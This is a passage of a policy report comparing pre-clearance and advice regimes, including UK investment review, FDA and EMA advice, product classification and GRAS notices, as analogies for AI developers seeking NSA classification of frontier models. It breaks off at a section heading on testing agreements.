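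The UK Government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* states that an acquisition subject to compulsory notification is void in law if it closes before approval, although the buyer can apply for approval afterwards. A void purchase can cause trouble even if no official notices it, because the buyer does not legally own the shares. A bank lending against the company, or a later purchaser, will probably ask to see the approval.

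If a buyer is not required to notify the government of a deal, the government can still call it in for review for up to five years after completion, but must do so within six months of becoming aware of it. The buyer can remove this risk by notifying voluntarily, for which there is no fee. Once the government accepts the notification, it has 30 working days to call the deal in or clear it. It cannot reopen a cleared deal unless someone gave it false or misleading information.

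In the year to March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications, of which 1,135 were compulsory, 147 were voluntary and 42 were requests to approve a deal after the fact. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports that the government called in 54 of the 1,220 notified deals it reviewed, or 4.4%, about the same share as the year before. It also called in six deals that nobody had notified, which Bristows attributes to officials' monitoring of the market. Clifford Chance also reports nine final orders, one that blocked a deal and eight that imposed conditions. Only five of the nine came from notified deals.

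Staff took an average of 11 working days to accept a compulsory notification and 13 to accept a voluntary one, before the 30-day review period started. When they called in a notified deal, they typically did so on the 29th or 30th day. A harmless deal can therefore take about eight weeks to clear. Deals that ended in a final order took a median of 122 working days from notification, or nearly six months.

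Voluntary notifications were only 11% of the total, although White & Case's *UK FDI* reports that they increased. One explanation is that the compulsory rules already cover most deals that would worry a cautious buyer. Another is that buyers outside the 17 areas see little risk in not notifying, since the government calls in six unnotified deals a year. Nobody publishes how many deals eligible for voluntary notification go unnotified, so take-up is as hard to calculate here as it would be for AI models.

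### Filing harmless deals as a precaution

Most deals that reach these authorities are harmless. In the UK, only 0.4% of notified deals ended with restrictions in the latest year. CFIUS has approved more than 90% of the deals it reviewed over the past five years, and about 70% in the first stage. Some parties had to file, while others filed for protection they were unlikely to need.

Filing as a precaution can make sense for a company. Suppose a British buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that its target falls within one of the 17 sensitive areas, and that a void purchase would cost £10 million to put right. Its expected loss from not filing is £500,000. Notifying takes a few weeks and some legal work, and clearance settles the question even if the rules never applied. More companies will file to be safe when the boundaries of the sensitive areas are less certain.

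Lawyers also encourage caution. Clifford Chance advises clients to consider approaching the government even over deals that would not ordinarily raise concerns, such as a reorganisation within one corporate group. A law firm earns fees from this work and takes the blame if a client fails to file, so it has little reason to recommend risking not filing. But the law requires some of these filings, because an internal reorganisation can count as an acquisition.

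The government bears much of the burden of precautionary filing. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) shows that UK notifications rose by 46% in two years, from 906 to 1,324. The average time to accept a compulsory notification rose from seven working days to 11 in the latest year. Staffing may also have contributed to the delay, but officials who must read more than a thousand routine files have less time for the sixty that need close attention.

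CFIUS completed its work on 347 declarations and notices in 2025, about a quarter of the UK's total, although the US economy is roughly eight times as large. Much of the difference comes from who must file. Buyers with UK links accounted for 72% of the notifications that the British government accepted, whereas CFIUS has no jurisdiction over purchases by American companies in the United States. Without these buyers, the UK figure would be roughly 350, almost the same as the American one.

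In the latest year, UK officials identified 42 possible cases of buyers closing a deal without the required approval, and imposed no fines. Companies still notify in large numbers, which suggests that they fear a void purchase more than a fine. The AI order poses no equivalent threat to a sale, because a customer's contract for a model is valid whether or not the developer asked the NSA about it. Banks or insurers could create similar pressure by insisting on seeing the NSA's answer before they use a model or cover losses from it.

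A fee would discourage some precautionary filings but, as with letter rulings, mainly those of small applicants. The British government instead plans to narrow the compulsory filing rules for some sectors, including AI, and widen them for others, such as data centres, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). The government may also exempt some reorganisations within a corporate group. Clifford Chance expects only a modest fall in filings unless the government substantially narrows the compulsory categories.

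## Advice meetings for drugs and devices

Companies that notify CFIUS or negotiate a pricing agreement want an answer the government will stand by, but makers of drugs and medical devices ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for advice thousands of times a year, knowing that the answers do not bind the agency. The FDA also offers drug companies written agreements that it can abandon only for a serious reason, but requests for them have fallen by about 70% since 2007.

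### Pre-Submissions for devices

Before a company applies to test a medical device on patients or to sell it, it can send the FDA a Pre-Submission, a formal set of written questions. The company might ask whether a laboratory test is adequate, how to design a clinical study, or what result would count as success. It can choose a written answer alone, or a written answer followed by a meeting or call. After a meeting, the company drafts minutes that record anything new, and the FDA can correct them. FDA staff answer simpler questions by phone or email.

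Staff aim to send written feedback within 70 days, or five days before the meeting if that comes sooner. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, they met this deadline for 4,033 of 4,087 requests from the 2024 fiscal year, or 99%, against a target of 80%. The target rose to 90% for 2025, and by the end of that fiscal year in September the FDA had met the deadline for 97% of the requests that had come due. The agency has a financial reason to be punctual, because the law lets it collect more in fees if it meets certain targets, including this one.

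The FDA charges no fee for a Pre-Submission. Device companies help fund the advice through their registration and marketing application fees, whether or not they use it. The main burden of asking is therefore preparing the questions, whereas a taxpayer pays up to $43,700 for a letter ruling, plus any legal fees.

In 2025 the FDA received 4,502 Pre-Submissions and 4,310 applications through the three main routes to market. Five years earlier, it had received more applications than Pre-Submissions. These figures do not give a rate of take-up, because one device can generate several requests and some devices never reach an application. The FDA closed 115 of the 4,202 requests from 2024 without giving feedback, so companies withdrew at most 3% of them, compared with 29% of CFIUS notices in 2025. Companies have little reason to withdraw a Pre-Submission because it does not lead to a formal decision.

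A July 2026 draft agreement between the FDA and industry would speed up answers to companies' further questions. A company could send a short follow-up on one topic within 180 days of an earlier Pre-Submission and get a written answer in 45 days, according to Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*.

### Meetings during drug development

Drug developers usually meet the FDA at set stages. They can ask for a meeting before the first human trial, after the mid-sized phase 2 trials that look for early signs of benefit, and before they apply for approval. Other types of meeting cover a stalled programme, a narrow question, or an unusually novel product at a very early stage.

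| Requests by fiscal year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device Pre-Submissions | 3,383 | 3,172 | 3,180 | 3,911 | 4,202 | 4,502 |
| Drug meetings, all types | 4,686 | 4,563 | 4,388 | 4,432 | 4,936 | 5,187 |
| Special protocol assessments | 148 | 150 | 167 | 139 | 107 | 133 |

The drug figures are totals across meeting types from FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. The last row counts requests for the binding agreement. Companies filed 157 new marketing applications for drugs in 2025, so there were about 33 meeting requests per application. Most drugs never reach the application stage, but the ratio gives a rough idea of how routine it is to request a meeting.

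The FDA arranged a meeting or sent a written reply for about 94% of the 2024 requests, and just over half of these were written replies alone. It is less punctual with drug meetings than with devices. It met its 60-day limit for 80% of meetings in the largest category and its 70-day limit for 83% of those held at the end of a trial phase, against a target of 90% for both. It did better with minutes, sending 94% within 30 days. Advice also competes with application reviews for staff time. When meeting requests rose from 1,662 in 2001 to 2,430 in 2005, the FDA noted that the same staff handled both.

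Under FDA regulations, what an official says at a meeting is that person's best judgement at the time and does not bind the agency. But staff seldom reverse themselves without a reason, because the company can point to the minutes.

Companies can ask the FDA for advice without alerting competitors. FDA staff are not allowed to reveal that a company has applied to test a drug on people unless that fact is already public, and a similar rule covers applications to test higher-risk devices. After approving a new drug, the FDA publishes much of its review, often with the minutes of earlier meetings. By then rivals can buy the product, so they learn less from the minutes than they would have before approval.

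### The special protocol assessment

In 1997 Congress gave drug companies a way to get a firmer answer. In a special protocol assessment, a company submits the full plan for a trial, and the FDA aims to say within 45 days whether the design could support approval. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) lists what an agreement typically covers, including who can enter the trial, the dose, the outcomes measured and the planned analysis. The company must submit the plan before the trial starts, and normally has to meet the FDA about the trial first.

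If the two sides agree, the FDA may not change its position on those elements after the trial begins unless it identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. The agreement does not cover every detail of the trial, and does not guarantee that the FDA will approve the drug or even accept the application for review. The company loses the protection if it departs from the agreed plan without the FDA's consent.

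Requests rose from 125 in 2001 to 456 in 2007, according to FDA reports for the period, including the *FY 2007 Performance Report to the President and Congress*. By 2020 they had fallen to 148. Some of these requests concern animal studies or tests of how long a drug keeps, so fewer still concern human trials. Requests for ordinary meetings more than doubled between 2005 and 2025.

A likely reason for the fall is that the agreement adds little to what a company has already learned at the meeting. To get it, the company has to finish its plan early, often wait at least six more weeks, and then keep to the plan even if it thinks of a better one. The FDA has also said that companies need not treat a formal agreement as the goal of the discussions, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Says "Agreement" Does Not Have To Be Holy Grail Of SPA* (2009). Slow answers do not explain the fall, since the FDA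 met its 45-day deadline for 95% of requests in 2024.

### How Amarin lost its agreement

Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The FDA approved it in 2012 for people with levels above 500 milligrams per decilitre. Amarin also wanted to sell it to the much larger group of people who take statins and have levels between 200 and 499. Under a special protocol assessment, the FDA agreed that a trial called ANCHOR could measure triglycerides instead of counting heart attacks, which would have required many more patients and several more years. In 2011 Amarin announced that ANCHOR had succeeded.

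Meanwhile, trials of other drugs that lower triglycerides had found that adding them to a statin did not clearly prevent heart attacks or strokes. In October 2013 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 against approving the wider use, and later that month the agency rescinded the agreement. BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013) reported that the FDA did so because it no longer considered lower triglycerides enough to show that a drug reduced cardiovascular risk in these patients. Amarin had to tell its investors, and its shares fell 15% in after-hours trading.

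Amarin appealed, arguing that the advisers would have supported approval if the FDA had asked them about the use the agreement covered. In January 2014 the FDA division responsible declined to reinstate the agreement, and Amarin's shares fell another 24%, according to BioCentury's *FDA declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA* (2014). The FDA then refused to approve the wider use without direct evidence that the drug prevented cardiovascular events. Amarin sued over its right to tell doctors about the ANCHOR results. The settlement allowed "truthful and non-misleading" promotion of the unapproved use, according to Premier Research, a clinical trial contractor. In December 2019 the FDA approved Vascepa for reducing cardiovascular risk, after a trial with more than 8,000 patients found about a quarter fewer major events among those who took it.

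The FDA had a reasonable scientific case, and Amarin had run the trial the two sides had agreed on. The agreement includes an exception for this situation, much as a change in the law can end a tax ruling. Pink Sheet later reported the FDA's estimate that it ends these agreements on such grounds less than 1% of the time. But the risk is highest where the science is changing fastest, and a binding answer about an AI model's hacking ability would probably need a similar exception for new attack methods.

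Requests fell by two thirds between 2007 and 2020, but the fall cannot be attributed to Amarin because the figures for those two years do not show how much of it came before 2013.

### Scientific advice in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates many new drugs for the whole EU, offers companies a similar service called scientific advice. The agency charges a fee and takes 40 to 70 days to respond. A working party of experts prepares the advice, and the committee that will later assess the drug approves it. The advice is not legally binding, but it reflects the standards that the committee will apply, as EMA official Regnström explained to small companies in *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* (2017).

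The experts discuss plans for future studies and do not judge results in advance, according to *Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice*. This keeps the advice separate from the decision on the drug. The French drug bulletin Prescrire still objected to the secrecy, arguing in *EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018) that a public agency should set standards through published guidelines instead of tailoring confidential advice to each company.

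Regnström led a study of 188 applications decided between 2004 and 2007. *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (Hofer, Jakobsson and Zafiropoulos, 2015) covers 232 applications submitted between 2008 and 2012. Both studies counted a company as following the advice if its main trials matched the advice on the outcome measured, the comparison treatment and the statistical methods. The table gives the share of applications that succeeded. The figures for the earlier study were calculated from its published totals and odds ratios.

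| | 2004–2007 | 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 97% of 39 | 84% of 88 |
| Did not follow it | 30% of 20 | 43% of 30 |
| Did not ask | 72% of 129 | 70% of 89 |

The later study also included 25 applicants that received advice but whose compliance could not be assessed. Among all companies that asked for advice, 75% succeeded in the earlier study and 74% in the later one, hardly more than among companies that did not ask. Success rates differed widely between companies that followed the advice and those that did not.

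The later study also tracked how trial designs changed after companies asked the EMA for advice. The agency's experts found 79 of 118 designs unacceptable. Fifty of those companies changed their plans, and 86% of them won approval, about the same share as among companies whose designs were acceptable from the start. Of the 29 that kept their original plans, 41% won approval.

### Does following the advice cause approval?

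Mezher (2015) reported the later study for a regulatory affairs society under the headline *EMA Says Complying With its Scientific Advice Raises Likelihood of Approval*. The evidence doesn't establish the causal effect that "raises" implies, because companies that follow the advice may have better drugs, more money or more experience, and might have won approval without it.

Company size is the most obvious difference between applicants. Aronsson (2009), in *EMEA Performance Indicators Pre-Authorisation*, reported that 46% of applications from the 20 largest drug companies had received advice, 84% of those complied with it, and 89% of all the group's applications succeeded. For companies outside the top 150, the figures were 29%, 36% and 50%. A small company may know that the experts want a longer trial against a standard treatment but be unable to pay for it.

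Regnström's team found that following the advice still predicted success after they adjusted for company size. They estimated that the odds of success for companies that followed it were about 15 times those of companies that did not ask for advice. This estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 2 to 111, because only one of the 39 applicants that followed the advice failed. Adjusting for company size also does not account for how good the drug was.

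The number of major objections, the serious problems that could block approval, is stronger evidence that the companies differed anyway. In *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency*, companies that followed the advice faced an average of 5.2 major objections, compared with 9.6 for those that did not. The study measured compliance only on trial design, yet more than half of the gap came from manufacturing quality and preclinical work, where companies that followed the advice averaged 1.6 objections and the others 4.3. Following advice on trial design should not improve manufacturing or preclinical work, so the companies that followed it were probably better at those too.

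These results could appear even if advice had no effect. Advice might only separate companies that can meet the EMA's standards from those that cannot. The first group would then succeed more often than the second, while companies that asked for advice would, on average, succeed as often as those that did not. The approval rates look much like this.

But companies that don't ask for advice may have easier cases, which would hide a real benefit. In *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs*, 78 of 96 applicants had sought the EMA's advice. Most drugs from the other applicants were not the first of their class, so their developers could copy a trial design that regulators had already accepted. If companies with harder cases ask for advice and then do as well as the rest, the advice may have helped them catch up. The best evidence for this is the 50 companies that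 changed their designs, although they too chose to change and could afford it. The advice probably helps, but the studies cannot show how much.

### Why companies keep asking

A company can find advice worthwhile without proof that it raises the chance of approval. It cannot sell a new drug without approval, so the regulator will examine its trial whether or not it seeks advice. The chance of examination, q in the decision rule set out earlier, is therefore 1, whereas a typical taxpayer has about a 1% chance of being audited.

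The possible loss is also large, because a company that learns of a flaw after the trial may have to repeat the trial. In an invented example, a trial costs $50 million, correcting its design beforehand costs $10 million, and preparing for a meeting costs $500,000. If there is a 5% chance that the regulator will reject the design, asking saves $2 million on average, four times the cost of preparing for the meeting. Asking saves more than it costs if that chance is above 1.25%. The EMA's experts rejected two thirds of the designs in the later study, although companies with doubts were probably more likely to ask.

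Asking also seldom creates a burden that the company could have avoided. A company may not welcome being told to measure heart attacks instead of blood fats, but the FDA would have applied the same standard to the finished trial. Sometimes, though, a company might have got away with a weaker study if nobody had raised the issue in advance, and departing from written advice is harder to explain than never having had any. The choice is also different for a company that is unsure whether its product needs approval at all, since a formal request about the product's class could bring it under stricter rules.

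Because the advice is not binding, staff can comment on an unfinished plan without committing the agency to it, and the company can ignore comments it thinks are wrong. A binding answer requires a complete plan that does not change afterward. A non-binding process may therefore suit an AI model in training better than a formal classification. The NSA could advise a developer on which hacking tests to run and how to interpret the results, without deciding whether the model is covered.

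However, section 3 of the AI order does not require every developer to get approval later. Early advice would therefore be most useful to the largest developers, whose releases the NSA will notice anyway.

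## Asking regulators which rules apply to a medical or food product

FDA advice helps a company satisfy rules it knows will apply, but sometimes a company does not know which rules will apply. A wound dressing soaked in an antibiotic could count as a device or a drug, and the classification can decide whether the company needs laboratory tests or large clinical trials. Regulators in the United States and Europe will give an answer, or at least a view, when asked. These requests are the closest older parallels to a developer's request to the NSA, because the company asks about the product itself, often while still developing it.

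The table sets out five such processes. In the last, a company tells the FDA what it has already decided.

| Process | What the company sends | Deadline | Force of the answer | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA Request for Designation | Up to 15 pages, with its own proposed answer | 60 days, after which the proposal stands | Binding | Some decisions |
| FDA Pre-Request for Designation | A description of any length | 60-day goal | Not binding | None |
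| FDA 513(g) request on device class | A description, the intended use and a fee | 60 days, with no default | Not binding | None routinely |
| European classification of advanced therapies | A description of the product | 60 days | Not binding | Summary |
| FDA notice on a food ingredient | The full safety case | 180 days, plus one extension of 90 | Not an approval | Notice and reply |

### A binding answer with a default

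The FDA divides medical products among three centres, one for drugs, one for devices and one for biological products such as vaccines. Some products combine these categories, such as a syringe prefilled with a drug. The FDA assigns a combination to the centre responsible for the part that provides the most important therapeutic effect. A company that is unsure of its product's category or centre can file a Request for Designation with the FDA's Office of Combination Products.

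The company must recommend an answer in its request. The FDA must decide within 60 days of accepting the request for review. If it misses the deadline, the company's recommendation takes effect, under a regulation that FindLaw reproduces. The decision binds the FDA, which can change it only with the company's consent or for public health reasons based on scientific evidence.

The default seems to keep decisions on time. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* on combination products, the office issued 11 decisions in the 2024 fiscal year, all of them on time, and the median decision took the full 60 days. By contrast, the office met its 60-day goal for only 74% of its answers to informal Pre-Requests for Designation, which have no default.

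However, the 60 days start only when the office accepts a request as complete. In 2024 it received 48 formal requests and turned back 34, or 71%, for lack of information. In 2009, according to FDA's *Combination Products*, it turned back 25 of 51. The default gives staff a reason to be strict, because accepting a request too early could lead to a binding decision if they miss the deadline. But they also turned back 44% of informal requests, which have no default, so many submissions probably are incomplete. An AI developer guaranteed an answer in 60 days might likewise spend months getting its request accepted as complete.

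A default answer would also be riskier with AI models. If the FDA misses its deadline, one of its centres will still regulate the product, though perhaps not the one best suited to it. If the NSA missed a similar deadline and the developer's own view took effect, a very capable model could end up outside the class. A milder default could protect the developer only until the NSA answered.

Companies can also challenge a binding answer in court. Genus Medical Technologies made a barium liquid that patients swallow before an X-ray, and asked the FDA to treat it as a device. The FDA accepted that the liquid seemed to meet the legal definition of a device but classified it as a drug because it also fit the broader definition of a drug. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could not regulate a product as a drug if it met the device definition. Congress later amended the law so that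 products of this kind count as drugs. Genus won because both definitions were public and a court could compare them with the product. A classified threshold would make such a challenge harder.

### Why most companies ask informally

Companies can first send the same office a Pre-Request for Designation to get a preliminary view that does not bind the FDA. They use this route far more often than the formal request.

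| Fiscal year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding decisions | 9 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Informal answers | 79 | 46 | 49 | 60 | 39 |
| New applications for combination products | 557 | 596 | 674 | 735 | 645 |

Over the five years the office gave 273 informal answers and 35 binding ones. Informal requests have no page limit, and staff can discuss the product with the company, which can help if the design is unfinished. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the FDA planned to check each informal request for completeness within five business days. Informal answers are usually quicker, with a median of 45 days in 2024, but their timing is less predictable. Two of the answers completed that year were to requests from 2022.

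The informal answer may also be nearly as good as a formal one. According to MedDeviceGuide, a commercial guide for device makers, FDA staff treat the informal answer as a decision in almost all later dealings, as long as the product does not change. The guide recommends using the informal route to preview the formal answer. If the guide is right, a formal request is most useful when a company disagrees with the preliminary view or needs certainty for an investor.

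Withdrawals look less strategic here than in tax or foreign investment review. In 2024, companies withdrew five formal requests and 16 of the 82 informal ones. The FDA explained that some had learned during the completeness check that they did not need to ask, and others had filed by mistake.

In 2024, the office gave 33 formal and informal answers about combination products, about one for every 20 new applications for such products. This ratio is a poor measure of companies' reluctance to ask, because most applicants already know the answer. For example, 139 of the 645 applications were for generic copies of existing drugs. According to RAPS, the FDA has proposed to state in its regulations that a company needs a formal request only when the classification is unclear. A company can often determine the classification itself from the published definitions and similar products on sale.

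### Paying to ask about a device's class

A company that knows its product is a device may still not know the device's class. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Devices in the middle class usually need a notification showing that they are equivalent to one already on the market, and devices in the highest class need full approval. The application fee for the 2027 fiscal year is $28,653 for a notification and $636,732 for full approval, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

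Section 513(g) of the main US food and drug law lets anyone ask the FDA in writing which class a device belongs to and what requirements apply. The law gives the agency 60 days to answer, but a late answer has no automatic consequence. The reply is based on the company's description of the device, and it does not bind the agency or permit the company to sell the device. If the company later makes a stronger medical claim for the product, the answer may no longer apply.

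The FDA charges $8,596 for this non-binding answer, or $4,298 for a small business, whereas Pre-Submissions are free. Asking whether a notification is needed costs a large company 30% of the fee for filing one, and a small company 60%, because small companies get a bigger discount on notifications. A small company that is fairly sure its product belongs in the middle class may do better to file a notification without asking. These fees don't include testing, which can cost much more than either, so a company facing expensive tests has more reason to ask first.

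Companies can answer easy classification questions for free by searching the FDA's public database of device types, and the fee for a 513(g) request discourages them from asking the FDA instead. The companies that gain most from a request are therefore those that cannot find a close match in the database.

### Classifying gene and cell therapies in Europe

Cell therapies are harder to classify, because the same cells can fall under different rules depending on their use. If a surgeon transplants bone marrow to restore a patient's blood, the EU's rules on donated tissues and cells apply. If a company prepares bone marrow cells to repair a damaged heart, the cells have a new function, so the product counts as an advanced therapy medicine. The company then needs an EU-wide marketing authorisation, which requires much more evidence.

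Under a 2007 EU regulation, a company developing a product based on genes, cells or tissues can ask the EMA whether it is an advanced therapy. The EMA's specialist committee consults the European Commission and answers within 60 days, free of charge. The answer is a scientific recommendation, so national authorities can reach a different view. It is still influential because the same committee assesses advanced therapies when companies apply to sell them.

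The regulation requires the EMA to publish a summary of each recommendation without commercially confidential details. Companies make dozens of requests a year, so the summaries have become informal precedents. A developer can look up how the committee classified similar cells for a similar use and often classify its own product without submitting a request, which saves work for both the developer and the committee.

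Publication harms these companies less than it harmed the companies that sought tax rulings from Luxembourg, whose savings depended on other governments not knowing. A biotechnology company will have to tell regulators about its product anyway, and often wants investors to hear about it. Publishing a summary of the cells and their use also does not weaken the test regulators apply, whereas publishing an NSA answer might weaken the NSA's test.

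### Food ingredients that companies approve themselves

US food law lets companies decide for themselves whether a new ingredient needs approval as a food additive. Since 1958, a new additive has needed FDA approval before sale unless qualified experts consider its intended use "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). A GRAS use must meet the same safety standard as an additive, which is a reasonable certainty of no harm, and the essential evidence must be public.

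A company may decide that its ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) and start selling it without telling anyone. According to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026), companies have had this freedom for nearly 70 years. The FDA calls this kind of self-classification an "independent conclusion" of GRAS status.

The FDA also runs a voluntary programme. It began as a pilot in 1998, and FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016) made it permanent. A company sends a notice explaining why it considers the use of an ingredient safe. After accepting the notice, the FDA has 180 days to respond and can extend this by 90. It can reply that it has no questions, or that the notice does not provide a sufficient basis for the company's conclusion. A "no questions" letter is not an approval, but food manufacturers may well prefer to buy an ingredient that has one. The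 FDA posts the notices and its replies in a public inventory.

In *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, a 2026 study of a proposal to make notices compulsory, the FDA's economists counted 1,309 notices under this programme between February 1998 and March 2025, about 50 a year. Foreign companies filed 47% of them, perhaps because American buyers know less about those suppliers and want more reassurance.

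### How many ingredients the FDA never hears about

The FDA does not know how many ingredients companies have approved for themselves. Its economists assumed between 1,000 and 3,000, and used the midpoint of 2,000. That would mean companies never notified the FDA of about 60% of ingredients, or between 43% and 70% across the full range.

These estimates are weak. The lower figure comes from a 2011 study based on interviews with people in the food industry and a review of public notices. The economists treated it as a minimum because years had passed, but they did no new survey for the upper one. The estimate also leaves out 1,740 flavourings that a trade association's expert panel has judged safe and that FDA regulations do not authorise. If these counted as ingredients that the FDA was never notified about, the share would rise to about 74%.

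The work of preparing a notice does little to explain why companies don't submit one. The economists estimated that it takes 180 hours, or about $11,800 at the wage rate they used. A company should already have the safety evidence, since it can't lawfully reach its own conclusion without it. It also loses little by waiting for the FDA to consider the notice, because it can sell the ingredient in the meantime.

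Under the decision rule set out earlier, a company gains little from asking. It breaks no rule by staying silent. The FDA could later decide that the ingredient is an unapproved additive, which would make it illegal to sell, but the agency seldom learns about an ingredient that nobody mentioned. In 2022, hundreds of people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained tara flour, a little-used plant protein. The FDA concluded only in 2024 that tara flour did not qualify as GRAS. For most companies that stay silent, q, the chance that the government acts, is probably close to zero.

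A notice also helps the company's competitors. The evidence must be public, so a rival that makes the same ingredient for the same use can point to the FDA's letter without filing anything. For packaging and other materials that touch food, the FDA has a separate programme whose clearance applies only to the company that filed. The economists noted that companies rarely submit GRAS notices for packaging materials because they generally prefer the exclusive clearance. A company has a stronger reason to apply when it keeps the benefit for itself. An NSA answer would have a similar advantage for a developer, since no competitor sells the same model.

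### Asking the FDA to stop

A company can ask the FDA to stop evaluating its notice, and many do.

| Outcome by March 2025 | Human food | Animal food |
|---|---|---|
| Notices filed | 1,234 | 75 |
| "No questions" | 924 | 37 |
| Stopped at the company's request | 203 | 28 |
| Insufficient basis | 17 | 6 |
| Pending | 90 | 4 |

Only 2% of completed notices ended in an "insufficient basis" letter, but 21% ended without the FDA accepting the company's case. Companies stopped ten evaluations for every one that ended in an unfavourable letter. Presumably many did so after the FDA raised doubts, though some may have wanted time to improve the notice and file again. A low refusal rate can therefore greatly understate how often the FDA disagrees with companies.

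Stopping an FDA evaluation currently has no regulatory consequences, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). The company may even keep selling the product, which Holland & Knight (2026) lists among the FDA's reasons for wanting to change the system. A taxpayer who withdraws a ruling request and goes ahead with the deal is worse off, because the IRS generally alerts the taxpayer's examiners. The public can see that an evaluation stopped, which may deter careful buyers, but the company avoids a finding against it.

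### The move to end silent self-classification

In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the FDA to explore ending companies' ability to sell ingredients as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) without notifying the agency. White House officials began reviewing a draft rule that December, according to JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS?*. The FDA published the proposal on August 11, 2026 and is accepting comments until December 9. For now, companies may therefore still classify an ingredient as GRAS themselves and sell it without telling the FDA.

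Under the proposal, a company would still decide for itself whether an ingredient is safe, and could still start selling it before notifying the FDA. But it would have to file a notice unless one of seven exceptions applied, such as an existing "no questions" letter covering the same use. For one year, companies could report ingredients already on sale in a shorter form, without the underlying safety data. The main notice requirement would take effect 18 months after the rule did, so if the FDA finished the rule in mid-2027, companies would have until early 2029 to comply.

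A company that stopped an evaluation would no longer have met its duty to notify, so stopping would be much less appealing. The FDA could also update or rescind its "no questions" letters, so they would give companies less lasting assurance. The economists expect about 99 extra notices a year, which would roughly triple the current number. That forecast depends on the same uncertain estimate of how many ingredients now go unreported.

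The penalty for failing to notify the FDA would be mild. According to DLA Piper (2026), the failure would not make an ingredient unlawful, but the FDA would consider it when choosing which ingredients to review. This raises q for companies that don't notify, without fining them. Under the present executive order, the NSA could similarly test released models first if their developers never asked for a classification.

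The FDA may not have the legal power to make GRAS notices mandatory. In 2016 it acknowledged that it lacked "express statutory authority to require companies to submit GRAS notices", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026). It now argues that other provisions imply this power, since it cannot find unapproved additives if companies do not report them. Lawyers expect a dispute over this argument. Congress could settle the question, but Gibson Dunn found that no bill on the subject had support from both parties.

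Critics also object that the proposal is too weak. Consumer Reports objects in *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026) that it still requires no safety evaluation before sale. FDA officials defended it at a webinar in October, saying it would give a clearer picture of the food supply while preserving the exemption from approval (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). Both descriptions are fair, because the FDA would learn which ingredients exist but would still have to find the dangerous ones after people had started eating them.

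### Letting a rival ask first

A company unsure how regulators will treat a new kind of product can also wait for a competitor to find out first. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of a new kind spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in the FDA's approval process than the devices that followed it. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier research on drugs had instead found an advantage for early entrants.

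Stern found that approval times for medical devices were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, but fell substantially once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that kind of device. This suggests that much of the delay comes from regulators working out what evidence to ask for, and that this delay falls on the first applicant. Small companies were also less likely to be first, which fits this explanation because they are least able to bear a long wait.

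The fees for lower-risk devices follow the same pattern. A company with a device unlike any on the market can ask the FDA to create a classification for it, for a standard fee of $191,020 in the 2027 fiscal year. Its competitors can then file ordinary notifications that compare their devices with the first one, for $28,653 each. The first company may still profit from applying first if it wins customers before competitors arrive, but a company with no clear lead has a good reason to wait for another to apply.

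The AI developer with the most capable model has less freedom to wait for another to go first, because nobody else has a comparable model to submit. Developers slightly behind it can let it go first. They would learn little from its answer if the NSA kept it secret, but they would deal with officials who had already decided which tests to run and how long to spend on them. In Stern's data, published guidelines reduced the delay. The NSA cannot easily do the same for a classified benchmark, but it could publish what a request should contain and how long an answer will take.

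## What American AI developers have done under voluntary review

The FDA counts the classification requests it receives and reports how many it answered, but nobody publishes such figures for AI models. The evidence on American developers therefore comes from news reports, company statements and a lawsuit. Since President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, developers have let officials test unreleased models, held back a launch at officials' request, and signed an accord at the White House. The main press accounts and the court filings do not describe any developer asking whether its model was a covered frontier model.

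Most of these episodes came before the government had finished its framework for handling such requests.

| Episode | Asked for a classification? | Gave access? | Changed a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, 2024 (OpenAI, Anthropic) | No class existed | Agreed to | No |
| Testing agreements, May 2026 (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI) | No class existed | Agreed to | No |
| Export controls, June 2026 (Anthropic) | None reported | Talks with officials | Yes, under an order |
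| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 (OpenAI) | None reported | Yes | Yes, at officials' request |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber, July 2026 (Google) | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| Accord, September 2026 (six companies) | None reported | None reported | No |

### Testing agreements before the order

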